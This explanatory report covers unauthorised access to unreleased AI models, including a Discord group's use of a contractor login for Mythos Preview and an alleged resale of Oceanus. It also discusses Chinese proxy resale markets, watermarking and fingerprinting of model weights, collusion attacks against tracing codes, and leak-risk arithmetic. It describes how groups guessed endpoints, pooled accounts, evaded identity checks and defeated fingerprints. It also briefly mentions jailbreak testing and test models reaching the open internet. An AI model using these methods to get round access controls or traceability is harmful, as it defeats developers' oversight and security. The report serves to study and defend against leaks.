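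Details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI, reportedly helped with the guess. Quiroz-Gutierrez described these details as knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor. So the breach seems to have made the guess easier, but not to have been enough by itself to give anyone access to Mythos. The press accounts do not name the contractor or specify which of Mercor's files were useful.

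If the group did have to guess how to reach Mythos, the contractor's worker had probably not been assigned to test it, since Anthropic or the contractor would have told an assigned tester how to connect. The server would then have accepted the worker's login for a model the worker had no permission to use. Anthropic has not said whether this happened or, if so, whether the faulty check was its own or the contractor's. The worker may instead have had permission to use Mythos, and the group may have had to guess only because it connected in some other way.

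Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the break-in had required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". His company sells defences against intruders, so he has an interest in making existing defences look weak, but nobody has suggested that the group used a more sophisticated method.

### What Anthropic confirmed

In its first statement, Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a contractor's systems, and that it had seen no effect on its own systems. It did not confirm that the report was true.

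A state agency provided better confirmation a week later. In its 28 April bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), the California Cybersecurity Integration Center wrote that Anthropic had reported revoking the unauthorised access and had no other concerns about access control. Anthropic could not have revoked access that nobody had, so the leak was almost certainly real.

The remaining details come from Bloomberg's source and from what the group chose to show. These include the claims that the group used the Mercor data, gained access on launch day and meant no harm. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, but it cannot show when the access began or what the members had done with it before.

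The accounts also differ on several points:

- **The number of people.** Bloomberg's source spoke of a handful of users, while the California agency, citing press reports, counted three individuals. Both could be right if three people used the model and others in the forum only knew about it.
- **The launch date.** The agency gave 14 April as the day Anthropic released the model to its partners. Anthropic's own announcement is dated 7 April, so the agency almost certainly made a mistake. With the later date, the group would have had the model for only one week before Bloomberg's report.
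- **The end of the access.** On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Bloomberg, wrote that the group could still use Mythos. The agency gave no date for the revocation, but it must have happened by 28 April. The group therefore had access for somewhere between two and three weeks, if it began on launch day.
- **Other models.** Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's assurance that it had no other concerns seems to contradict this, but the company may have meant that it had already dealt with the problem. Nobody has published evidence either way.

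### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic has not claimed that its own monitoring found the group. Its statement referred to a report, so the company may well have learned of the leak from Bloomberg. The group was small and used a valid login. The worker's employer was in the business of testing AI models, so unusual requests from its systems would not have looked suspicious.

The group also avoided using Mythos for hacking. The Next Web reported that its members described themselves as curious, while SiliconANGLE reported that they avoided offensive tasks so as not to attract attention. Both explanations may be true, since people who only wanted to try a new model would also have reason to avoid requests that might end their access. The second is less reassuring, because a group that holds back to avoid attention might behave differently if it thought nobody was watching.

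Tim Mackey, of the software security firm Black Duck, argued that Anthropic had invited the attempt by describing Mythos as too powerful to release. In effect, he said, the company had set a challenge like "capture the flag", a contest in which hackers prove that they have broken into a system. His explanation fits what is known of the group, which collected information about unreleased models and demonstrated its success to a reporter. A spy or criminal who got in the same way would have had no reason to contact Bloomberg, and Anthropic might not have learned of the leak for much longer.

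### No known attacks, but few ways to be sure

Some evidence suggests the Mythos leak did little harm. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has not reported any. The source's claim is weak evidence by itself, because someone close to the group would have an obvious reason to make it. Anthropic could presumably check its records of the group's requests, but it has not published any findings.

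Anthropic's broader review, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers malicious activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the leak. Only one case involved Mythos or its public relative Fable, and it was a case of illicit distillation (imitating a model from its answers). This is more useful than the source's word, but the review describes the most notable cases Anthropic detected, and the company seems not to have detected the Discord group on its own.

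David Lindner, the security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argued that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. He is probably right that a foreign intelligence service could have done it. Such a service could recruit a contractor's employee or steal a password, and it would have more practice at staying hidden than a group of enthusiasts.

Lindner's claim is a reasonable warning about how easily states could get access, but he offered no evidence that China had actually done so. The Discord group succeeded partly by luck, because one of its members already worked for the right company. A foreign intelligence service would have had to find such a person, and in the first days after the launch it might not have known whom to look for. The lack of reports of state access is only weak evidence against it, since a competent spy would leave few signs.

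The attackers Anthropic caught were using its ordinary models. A Russian espionage operation used Claude to help break into systems and sort the stolen data, targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Discord group had its borrowed login for about as long, and that login gave it access to a model much better at hacking. Nothing on record prevented the group's members from trying to do damage, so if they did none, it was because of who they were.

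The Next Web noted that the leak came while Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense, which had labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The dispute was about how safely Anthropic's AI could be controlled, and the company's opponents could now cite a model that it had failed to restrict to the users it had chosen. The California agency did not change its assessment of what Mythos could do, but it took the leak as showing that contractors' systems and preview accounts were part of the risk.

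### The Oceanus reports

On 3 June, the day after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, people noticed an unfamiliar model name, "claude-oceanus-v1-p", in the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their use of Anthropic's API. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that follows unreleased AI products, reported that red teamers had received access around the same time. Two days later, users on X posted images and 3D scenes that they said the model had made. TestingCatalog thought they looked better than existing models' work, but noted that nobody had independently confirmed this.

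The claim of a leak comes from Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (2026). The article reports that within hours of the model reaching its testers, an unidentified person resold API access through a proxy service in China at $16 per million input tokens. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for most of the testers while it investigated.

The article names no source for the sale or the pause. Its opening places the leak before the tests formally began, but a later paragraph places it afterwards. VPN Central found no official page about the model, but its review drew on the same two outlets, so it is not independent evidence.

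| Claim | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The name "claude-oceanus-v1-p" appeared in Anthropic's console on 3 June | TestingCatalog and Cyber Security News | Fairly good, though Anthropic did not comment |
| Red teamers received the model that day | The same two outlets | Plausible, because Anthropic later confirmed outside testing of a new model, but not this date or name |
| Oceanus made the pictures posted on 5 June | Users on X | Weak, since a picture does not identify the model that made it |
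| Someone resold access through a Chinese proxy | Cyber Security News | Weak, with one article and no named source |
| Anthropic paused the tests | Cyber Security News | Weak, for the same reason |

Even a real advertisement for Oceanus on a proxy service would not prove that anyone had sold the model, because proxy services often take money for one model and supply another. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an audit of 17 services by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. On a medical test, a model sold through proxies as Google's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent, while the official version scored almost 84 per cent. An unreleased model would be even easier to fake, because customers have no official version to compare it with.

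If the posted pictures came from Oceanus, somebody showed its output publicly before Anthropic announced the model. A tester could have done this by ignoring a confidentiality agreement, without any sale.

### What Oceanus probably became

On 9 June, six days after the name appeared, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic said they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed some of these restrictions for Mythos 5.

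Oceanus was most likely a test version of Fable 5. The timing fits, and rumours had already connected the name with the Mythos line. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, confirmed to Axios that outsiders had tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). But the launch announcement did not mention Oceanus or a leak, and Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed either since.

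The short interval also suggests that any pause was brief or affected few people, if it happened at all. Anthropic needed outside testing for the launch. It reported that participants in a public reward scheme had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting round the safeguards on any subject. Other outside organisations had also tested the safeguards, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which made some progress towards such a method in a brief first attempt. Some of this work may have happened before 3 June, but a company that had just discovered a serious leak among its testers would probably have found it hard to finish the tests and launch within six days.

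Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the shutdown of both new models on 12 June followed the government order barring foreign nationals. Nothing connects the shutdown with the alleged sale.

If the sale was real, its importance depends on which version the buyers received. If that version had Fable 5's safeguards, they would have gained less than a week's head start on a model that anyone could soon use. But testers sometimes receive versions with fewer safeguards, and after 9 June only approved organisations could get such versions. The reports do not specify which version the Oceanus testers had.

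It is also unclear whether a red teamer was responsible. Businesses such as the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 before its release, and an employee at any of them might have had a credential to sell. The alleged seller has not been identified.

### How proxy resellers make money

The story of the Oceanus sale was easy to believe because the market it described exists. Anthropic does not allow people in China to use Claude, but many of them do so through proxy resellers, which they call "transfer stations". The reseller runs a server outside China, collects a pool of accounts with Anthropic or another developer, and issues each customer a key. When a customer sends a request, the server forwards it through one of the pooled accounts and returns the answer. Markovic (2026) explains in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the developer sees the reseller's server and not the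 customer.

The work is divided among many small businesses. According to Qian, some register or buy accounts in bulk, and others supply the foreign phone numbers needed to open them. The transfer station handles payments and replaces accounts that the developer closes. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals. Few businesses do more than one or two of these jobs, so losing any one does little damage to the rest.

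Transfer stations often charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because their own costs are so low. They collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, buy other people's unused allowances, or divide a $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts come from people using stolen credit cards. Willison (2026) adds that resellers also send requests through companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, and those companies pay for the usage.

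The discount also carries hidden risks for the customer. The reseller may supply a cheaper model than the one advertised, or handle requests in a way that uses more tokens. It can also keep a copy of every request and answer. Programmers' sessions with Claude are useful for training other models, and several Chinese developers have said that resellers make most of their profit from these records rather than from fees. Qian found no proof that resellers sell the records systematically, although collections of Claude's answers of unclear origin are available online.

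Most customers seem to be ordinary programmers, students and academics who want a good model at a low price, but some are competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 messages per account, which would not look unusual for a single account.

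By the autumn of 2026 the business was very large. The network security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these servers in eight days of scanning, and later raised its count to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single company could shut down much of the trade. Most ran the same free program, sub2api, which can bill individual customers. Its GitHub page listed 26 commercial sponsors, 15 of which sold access to AI models.

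Team Cymru also examined the traffic of one cluster of 304 servers. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them and sent about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen of the servers passed requests directly to Anthropic, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4. This imbalance could be a sign of automated distillation, but coding assistants produce a similar one because they repeatedly send long files and receive short answers. The researchers could not read the messages and did not claim to know which explanation was correct.

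The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude and other models, according to someone who worked there. Unregistered transfer stations are illegal in China, but Qian found that the authorities leave most small ones alone.

Anthropic has tried to make accounts harder to obtain. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photograph of an identity document and a live selfie. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman, quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, said the company also works to detect and disrupt proxy networks. Account sellers have responded with forged documents, and Qian reports that some recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person.

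### What a tester could sell

There is no confirmed case of a tester selling access to an unreleased model. The Mythos group apparently paid nobody, and the Oceanus report is too weak to count as confirmation. But such a sale would now be easy to arrange.

Resellers normally compete to offer the same public models at the lowest price. They can get more access to those models by opening more accounts, but ordinary accounts don't give access to unreleased models. For that, they need someone the developer has already approved. A tester's credential also saves them from forging documents, because the developer has presumably checked the tester's identity.

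Customers would probably pay extra for early access to new models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that payments from digital wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above their normal level in the days after American developers launched new models. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, could not confirm why, but the obvious explanation is that customers were eager to try the new models.

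The alleged price of Oceanus is consistent with this. At $16 per million input tokens, it was 60 per cent higher than the official price of Fable 5 a few days later, in a market where customers expect large discounts. It was still well below the $25 Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview, so buyers who believed they were getting the successor to Mythos might have thought it cheap. The price makes economic sense, but someone inventing the story could also have chosen a believable one.

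The reseller already finds customers and collects their money, so a tester would not have to do either. Of the 100 services that Chainalysis surveyed, 40 accepted cryptocurrency, which a reseller could use to pay a tester without involving a bank. The tester would have almost no costs if the developer provided the access for free.

Team Cymru's figures allow a very rough estimate of the possible income. The 17 servers that sent requests directly to Anthropic averaged about 4.8 gigabytes each, apparently over eight days. If all of that was text, at around four bytes per token, the average would be about 1.2 billion tokens per server, worth some $19,000 at the alleged Oceanus price. The tester would have to share this with the reseller, and a usage limit on the account could reduce it considerably, but it is still a substantial sum for a contractor's employee who only has to hand over a password.

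Such heavy use would also be the seller's main problem. A few friends sharing a login might look like one busy tester, as the Mythos group apparently did. Hundreds of paying strangers would send far more requests, at all hours and on unrelated subjects, through an account that the developer had issued to a known person or company. The seller would have to limit the number of customers, and therefore the profit, or expect to lose the account within days.

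## Marking copies so that a leak can be traced

A leaked weight file, unlike a shared or resold login, isn't tied to an account. If every recipient got the same file, as probably happened with LLaMA, the developer can't identify the leaker by comparing the leaked copy with the original. To trace a leak from the file alone, the developer has to make each copy slightly different before sending it out.

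### Ownership marks and recipient marks

A developer can put the same hidden mark in every copy of a model. If the model later turns up under another name, the mark is evidence of where it came from. To find out who leaked it, the developer needs a different mark in each copy and a private list of who received which. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats showing a model's origin, identifying the leaker, and keeping the mark intact after changes to the model as three separate capabilities. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) cite the LLaMA and miqu leaks as reasons for their work in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They argue that an ownership mark alone makes nobody accountable, because it cannot show which customer leaked the model.

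VentureBeat quoted Mistral's chief executive as calling the leaked miqu file "quantised (and watermarked)". Mistral has not described the mark, and the public record does not show whether it was an ownership mark or a separate mark for each customer. An ownership mark would have let Mistral confirm that an anonymous upload was its own model. A separate mark for each customer would also explain how the company traced the file to one of them in about three days, but only a few customers had copies, and Mistral could have asked them. A customer's mark would not have identified the employee who leaked the file unless that person had a separately marked copy.

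### Writing a bit string into the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of hiding a mark in a neural network's weights. The paper used a small network that sorts pictures into categories.

The developer starts with a network, a string of bits to hide and a secret key. The key is a table of random numbers, with one row for each bit and one column for each weight in the marked part of the network. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.

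Suppose the row for one bit is 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and the three weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The total is 0.05 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.05, so the bit is 1. To make the bit 0, the developer can raise the middle weight to 0.25, which lowers the total to −0.01.

Training makes these adjustments. Ordinary training changes the weights step by step to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, and Uchida and colleagues added a second penalty for wrong bits:

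total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ × penalty for wrong bits

The number λ, set at 0.01, controls how much the mark counts during training. The key stays fixed while the weights change. A large network can do its task about equally well with many different sets of weights, so training can usually find a set that also contains the mark.

In the main test, Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer, using 576 averages of its weights. They recovered every bit, and the network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test pictures, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. When they forced the mark into a finished network without regard to its task, the error had risen to 10.57 per cent by the time every bit was right. But a developer can also mark a finished network by training it a little further with both penalties, and they suggested doing this to give each recipient an individual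 mark.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, did not change any of the mark's 256 bits. Deleting the smallest 65 per cent of the marked layer's weights changed none either, and deleting 80 per cent changed only two. Writing a second mark over the first made 31 per cent of the first mark's bits wrong in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4 per cent in the largest.

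### How long the code has to be

Ten bits can give 1,000 recipients different codes, since there are 1,024 ten-bit strings. But a code that short cannot rule out coincidence, because the key produces a string from any model of the right shape, marked or not. Uchida and colleagues found 53 per cent of the bits wrong in an unmarked network, close to the half expected by chance. With 1,000 of the 1,024 strings assigned, a test of almost any unrelated model would point to an innocent recipient.

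There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit codes. If 1,000 of them are in use and the developer requires a perfect match, an unmarked model matches one by chance about once in 4.3 million tests. If the developer accepts up to two wrong bits, to allow for damage to the model, each recipient's code matches 529 strings and the rate rises to about one in 8,000. A longer code allows for more damage without making false matches likely, which is one reason to use 256 bits.

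### Training secret prompts into the model

A developer can read bits hidden in a leaked model's weights only if it has those weights. If somebody runs the model behind an API, the developer can only send it prompts. The developer can prepare for this by training the model to give particular answers to secret prompts. Researchers usually call these pairs of prompts and answers fingerprints.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model first writes ordinary-looking prompts of 16 tokens. For each prompt, the developer chooses a one-token answer that is unusual but not absurd. It ranks the original model's possible answers from most to least likely, skips the top ones that together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. A model that would normally recommend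 bread with tomato soup might learn to say "rice". The developer then trains the model on these pairs, mixed with text that the original model wrote, and repeatedly pulls the weights back towards their old values during training so that other answers change little.

To test a suspect model, the developer sends all the prompts and counts the expected answers. Another model might give some of them by chance. If there are M prompts, and the developer picked each answer from k candidates, the probability of more than m chance matches is at most

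exp(−2 × (m − M/k)² / M)

With 100 prompts and three candidates each, requiring more than 60 matches keeps the false-positive rate below about one in 1.5 million. This bound holds only while the developer's random choices stay secret. The real rate should usually be much lower, because the original model gave the chosen answers an average probability of only 1.4 per cent.

Nasery and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to memorize 24,576 pairs of prompts and responses without significantly reducing its performance. Many prompts are useful because proving that a model was leaked may reveal the prompts used, and anyone running a leaked copy can then block them.

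### When recipients compare copies

Recipients who work together can sometimes confuse the trace. Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen explain in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) that copies of the same content differ only in their marks, so any difference between two copies reveals part of a mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of film reviewers whose early copies each have a code spread over the scenes. Reviewers who combine scenes from several copies can leak a version whose code matches none of the originals.

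Suppose one recipient's code is 10110010 and another's is 11100110. Their copies differ in the second, fourth and sixth places. The two recipients can choose either bit in each of those places, so they can produce eight codes, six of which belong to neither of them. One of the six is 11110010, and if a third recipient has that code, the developer will suspect the wrong company. The two recipients cannot detect the five places where their codes agree, so those bits remain as evidence.

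That evidence is too weak in the earlier example of 1,000 recipients with 32-bit codes, where two random codes agree in about 16 places. The developer can look for pairs of recipients who could have made the forged code, meaning pairs whose shared bits all appear in it, but about 50 pairs of innocent recipients would pass this test by chance. With 64-bit codes, the expected number of such pairs falls to about 0.005.

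Checking every possible group of recipients becomes impractical as the groups get larger. The mathematician Gábor Tardos devised a code that lets the developer score each recipient separately. For each position in the code, the developer secretly chooses a probability, then randomly sets each recipient's bit to 1 with that probability. When a forged copy appears, recipients gain points for bits that match it, with more points for rarer bits. The standard later version also subtracts points for mismatches.

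The code's length must grow with the square of the number of colluders. Over m bits, the colluders' combined score grows roughly in proportion to m, so each of c colluders averages about m/c. An innocent recipient's score averages around zero but varies by chance, and this variation grows with √m. The colluders stand out only if m/c is several times larger than √m, which requires m to be well above c².

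Tardos's original code needs 100 × c² × ln(1/ε) bits to trace a copy made by c colluders, where ε is the accepted chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. If that chance is one in a million, and the logarithm is rounded up to 14, the code needs 5,600 bits for two colluders and 140,000 for ten. Later versions are much shorter, but their length still grows with the square of the number of colluders. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that many existing model marks may hold too few bits for such codes. It proposes marks that make any combination of copies unusable, which would prevent leaks of combined copies instead of tracing them.

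Secret prompts can also identify colluders. Nasery and colleagues assigned each prompt to a random 24.3 per cent of 2,048 copies, then gave each recipient a point for every one of their prompts that produced its secret answer in the leaked model. With 2,048 prompts, a lone leaker would score about 498 and an innocent recipient about 121. They also tested groups of three who ran their copies side by side and, for example, refused any question on which the copies disagreed. With more than about 2,048 prompts, the method almost always identified at least one member. Larger groups would require many more prompts, but they considered such groups unlikely because running several models multiplies the cost, an argument that does not apply to people who average their copies into one model.

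Liu and colleagues tested averaging. Their method is for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Each customer's code has 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which is equivalent to 32 bits. The developer trains one small add-on for each possible value of each symbol, 64 in all, and merges the 16 that match the customer's code into the weights. Training all 64 for OLMoE, the smallest model they tried, took 1.3 hours, and making each copy then took 0.6 seconds. Secret trigger words activate particular sub-networks, which reveal the code. The developer can also detect the add-ons directly in the weights.

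When up to five of 10,000 customers averaged their copies, the method correctly identified all of them. A 32-bit code is enough here because averaging leaves a weakened trace of each colluder's symbols. Tardos's much longer codes are designed for the harder case in the film example, where colluders leave only the version they choose.

### Quantisation, fine-tuning and merging

A mark also has to survive ordinary changes to the model. People quantised, fine-tuned and merged miqu, mostly without trying to hide its origin. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends testing marks against all three.

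*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest recent comparison of methods and presents its own, SimPrint. SimPrint uses 192 ordinary questions that each have two acceptable answers, and editing the model changes its preferred answer to about half of them. The pattern of answers encodes 24 characters. Eight identify the owner, and the other 16 are redundant, so the developer can recover the identity even if any eight of the 24 characters are wrong.

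The table shows their success rates in per cent, first for Llama3-8B and then for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The merge used equal parts of the marked model and another model.

| Method | Unchanged | Fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions | Quantised to 4 bits | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100 / 100 | 80 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Nasery and colleagues' method | 88 / 10 | 84 / 9 | 88 / 10 | 0 / 4 |
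| CTCC | 100 / 62 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 41 | 99 / 0 |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| SimPrint | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Merging was the hardest test for the older methods, and none of them survived it on Qwen3-8B. SimPrint had a perfect record, but its inventors ran the comparison. They also got only 10 per cent from Nasery and colleagues' method on an unchanged Qwen model, which suggests they had trouble setting it up. A method that scores below 100 per cent can still be useful, because a developer with hundreds of prompts does not need all of them to work.

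Other tests give different results for the same methods. *DNF* (2026) found that Instructional Fingerprinting still worked 100 per cent of the time after two rounds of fine-tuning, while the success rate of HashChain, another prompt method, fell to zero. *KinGuard* (2026) judged a version of Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable after fine-tuning. In Nasery and colleagues' own test on Llama-3.1-8B, 77 per cent of 1,024 prompts still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, against 9 per cent for natural prompts with completely random answers. The results evidently depend heavily on the model, training data and prompts used.

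Quantisation is usually less of a problem. *FPEdit* (2025) reported that marks made with its own method survived quantisation almost perfectly, but found that marks generally weakened as a merge included a larger share of an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues could read every customer's code from the weights after two common kinds of quantisation, even at 2 bits per weight, which left some of the models unusable. After ordinary fine-tuning, they recovered at least 98 per cent of the symbols.

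With these marks, the models kept 96.9 per cent of their original accuracy on average, but one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8 to 49.9. A customer paying for the model might well object to that drop.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that deliberate attempts to avoid detection defeated several published methods, in at least one case without making the model less useful. Most of these experiments tested only whether an owner could recognise its model. Hong and colleagues, for example, used a single owner's identity, so their results do not show that a developer could tell 1,000 recipients apart.

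### Keys, logs and decoys for hosted models

A developer can trace use of a hosted model without marking the model, because every request includes a credential, such as an access key. The developer can trace a request to one person's account if each person has a separate key, but only to the company if everyone there shares one. Server logs can also record the time, network address and text of each request, so the developer can spot, for instance, one tester's key in use from two countries at once.

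Anthropic has used its logs to identify people who hid behind many accounts. In its report on distillation, Anthropic said it had linked one campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax through details of the requests and the servers that sent them, and had checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. The campaign was still running when Anthropic found it.

A developer can also search old logs once it knows what to look for. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company found four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. These incidents were not leaks, but a similar search could find unapproved use of a model if the developer had kept the records. Developers do not keep them for testers with zero-data retention.

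A log identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may be using it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* lists stolen credentials as one source of the resellers' cheap access. A tester whose key turns up at a reseller may have sold it or had it stolen. The login in the Mythos case belonged to a contractor's worker, but the log alone could not show who was using it.

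Decoy credentials can help a developer find out where a theft happened. The developer creates a genuine-looking key that nobody has a reason to use and leaves it in one partner's password store or project files. Any attempt to use the key sets off an alarm, and because the developer put it in only one place, the alarm also shows where it was taken from. A decoy does not help identify a tester who shares their own working key.

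Anthropic might have caught the Mythos group by setting up a few plausible decoy addresses for the model and watching for requests to them. According to VKTR, the members tried several ways to reach the model before they guessed its address. No developer has said that it used decoys in any of the known leaks.

### Whether tracing deters people

Tracing can deter people from leaking a model only if they expect the developer to identify them and take action. The known cases give them little reason to expect that.

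| Leak | What could identify the source | Publicly identified? | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | A personal download link in the torrent | No | None |
| miqu | A short customer list and perhaps a watermark | No | None |
| NovelAI | Perhaps login records | No | None for the intruder |
| Sora | The artists' tokens and signatures | Some, by choice | Loss of access, which all the artists shared |
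| Mythos Preview | A contractor's login | No | Anthropic revoked the access |
| Oceanus (unconfirmed) | Testers' accounts | No | None |

Apart from the Sora artists who signed their letter, nobody in these cases has been publicly identified. Meta had perhaps the best evidence, but Analytics India Magazine saw no sign that the company acted in the first few days, and no public action against the leaker followed. This suggests that a lack of evidence was not always what prevented public action.

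Some leakers may have faced consequences that were not made public, such as losing their jobs. Bloomberg's source on Mythos, who was close to the group involved, feared reprisal.

The table also omits everyone who thought about leaking a model and decided not to. Most researchers who received LLaMA never posted it, but there is no way to tell how many were afraid of being traced and how many had no wish to leak it.

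Individual marks, like contracts, probably influence companies more than they influence employees. A company that knows its copy is traceable has a reason to limit who can copy the file and to record who does. The developer therefore has to tell customers that their copies are marked, though not how. It also has to investigate before blaming anyone, because a copy that an intruder stole from a careful customer would still carry that customer's mark.

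## How likely a leak is, and how soon

A developer takes a small risk of a leak with each outsider it gives a model to, and these risks add up. The total risk would be simple to calculate, but nobody has good figures to use.

### A simple model

Suppose that n people have access to a model and that each of them leaks it on a given day with probability p. One person gets through one day without leaking it with probability 1 − p. If everyone acts independently, all n people get through T days with probability (1 − p)^(nT), so the chance of at least one leak is

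1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

If p = 1 in 10,000 and T = 7 days, the chance of a leak is about 3 per cent with 50 people and about 50 per cent with 1,000. The value of p is invented, only to illustrate the formula.

By the same formula, a leak at this rate becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 person-days, where a person-day is one person's access for one day. A group of 50 reaches that total in about 139 days, and a group of 1,000 in about a week.

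Longer access therefore adds risk, just as adding people does. According to TestingCatalog, red teamers have typically received models a week or two before a wider release. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the US executive order of June 2026 allows the government to vet models for up to a month before release. For 100 testers at the invented rate, extending access from 14 days to 30 would raise the chance of a leak from 13 to 26 per cent.

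### Why the number of people matters more than the number of partners

Developers usually announce how many organisations have a model, but n in the formula is the number of people who can use or copy it. If 200 organisations each give five employees a login, 1,000 people have access, and the chance of a leak within a week is 50 per cent at the invented rate. If 40 organisations each give 50 employees a login, 2,000 people have access, and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

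David Lindner, the security chief who guessed that thousands of people could use Claude Mythos Preview, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" and became more likely with each addition to the group. He was counting partners' staff, but the leaked login belonged to a worker at a contractor that tested Anthropic's models, so even a complete list of the partners' users might not have included that worker.

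The film industry has had the same difficulty with screeners, the advance copies that studios send to awards voters. In the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy*, the founder of the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak said that voters probably don't leak them, and pointed to the outside firms that run the online streams and everyone who handles the discs before they reach voters. For a weight file, the equivalent group includes any administrator who can read the storage where a customer keeps it.

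### Where the assumptions fail

The formula gives everyone the same p, although some people are more likely to leak than others. This matters less than it might seem when each person's risk is small, because the total then depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual risks. Ten people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking on a given day add as much risk as 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a developer could identify the careless organisations, it could therefore remove much of the risk by excluding a few of them.

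Assuming that users leak independently is a more serious problem, because people at one vendor share the same login system, managers and habits. For example, a contractor with 1,000 users might have an even chance of having a badly built login system. If it does, each user leaks with probability 1 in 5,000 per day, and if it doesn't, nobody leaks. The average daily probability per user is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a leak in the first week falls from 50 to 38 per cent, because half the time there is no danger. If the system is bad, several leaks may happen at once.

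In this example, a quiet week lowers the chance that the contractor has the bad system from 50 to about 20 per cent, which makes a leak the next week less likely. In the simple formula, a quiet week doesn't change the chance of a leak the next week.

People can also decide to leak together, as the Sora artists did. About 20 people lent their names or access to one protest, so it makes little sense to treat them as 20 independent leaks.

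Finally, p depends on how many outsiders want the model. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement without any known leak, but a private group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. Publicity may have prompted the attempt, though the number of people with access may also have jumped that day. Resale is another incentive, because the grey market that Tom's Hardware describes gives testers a possible buyer that LLaMA's recipients did not have in 2023.

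### How long the known leaks took

The table leaves out NovelAI, which had given its model to nobody. A blank means that the public record has no answer.

| Case | From first access to leak | From leak to discovery | How it came to light | How long unapproved use lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (probably a researcher) | About a week | | Users posted images on 4chan | Indefinitely |
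| LLaMA | At most about a week | Same day | The leaker posted a torrent | Indefinitely |
| miqu | At most about four months | Same day; Mistral confirmed it about three days later | The leaker posted the files | Indefinitely |
| Sora | Up to 285 days | Immediate | The testers announced it | About three hours |
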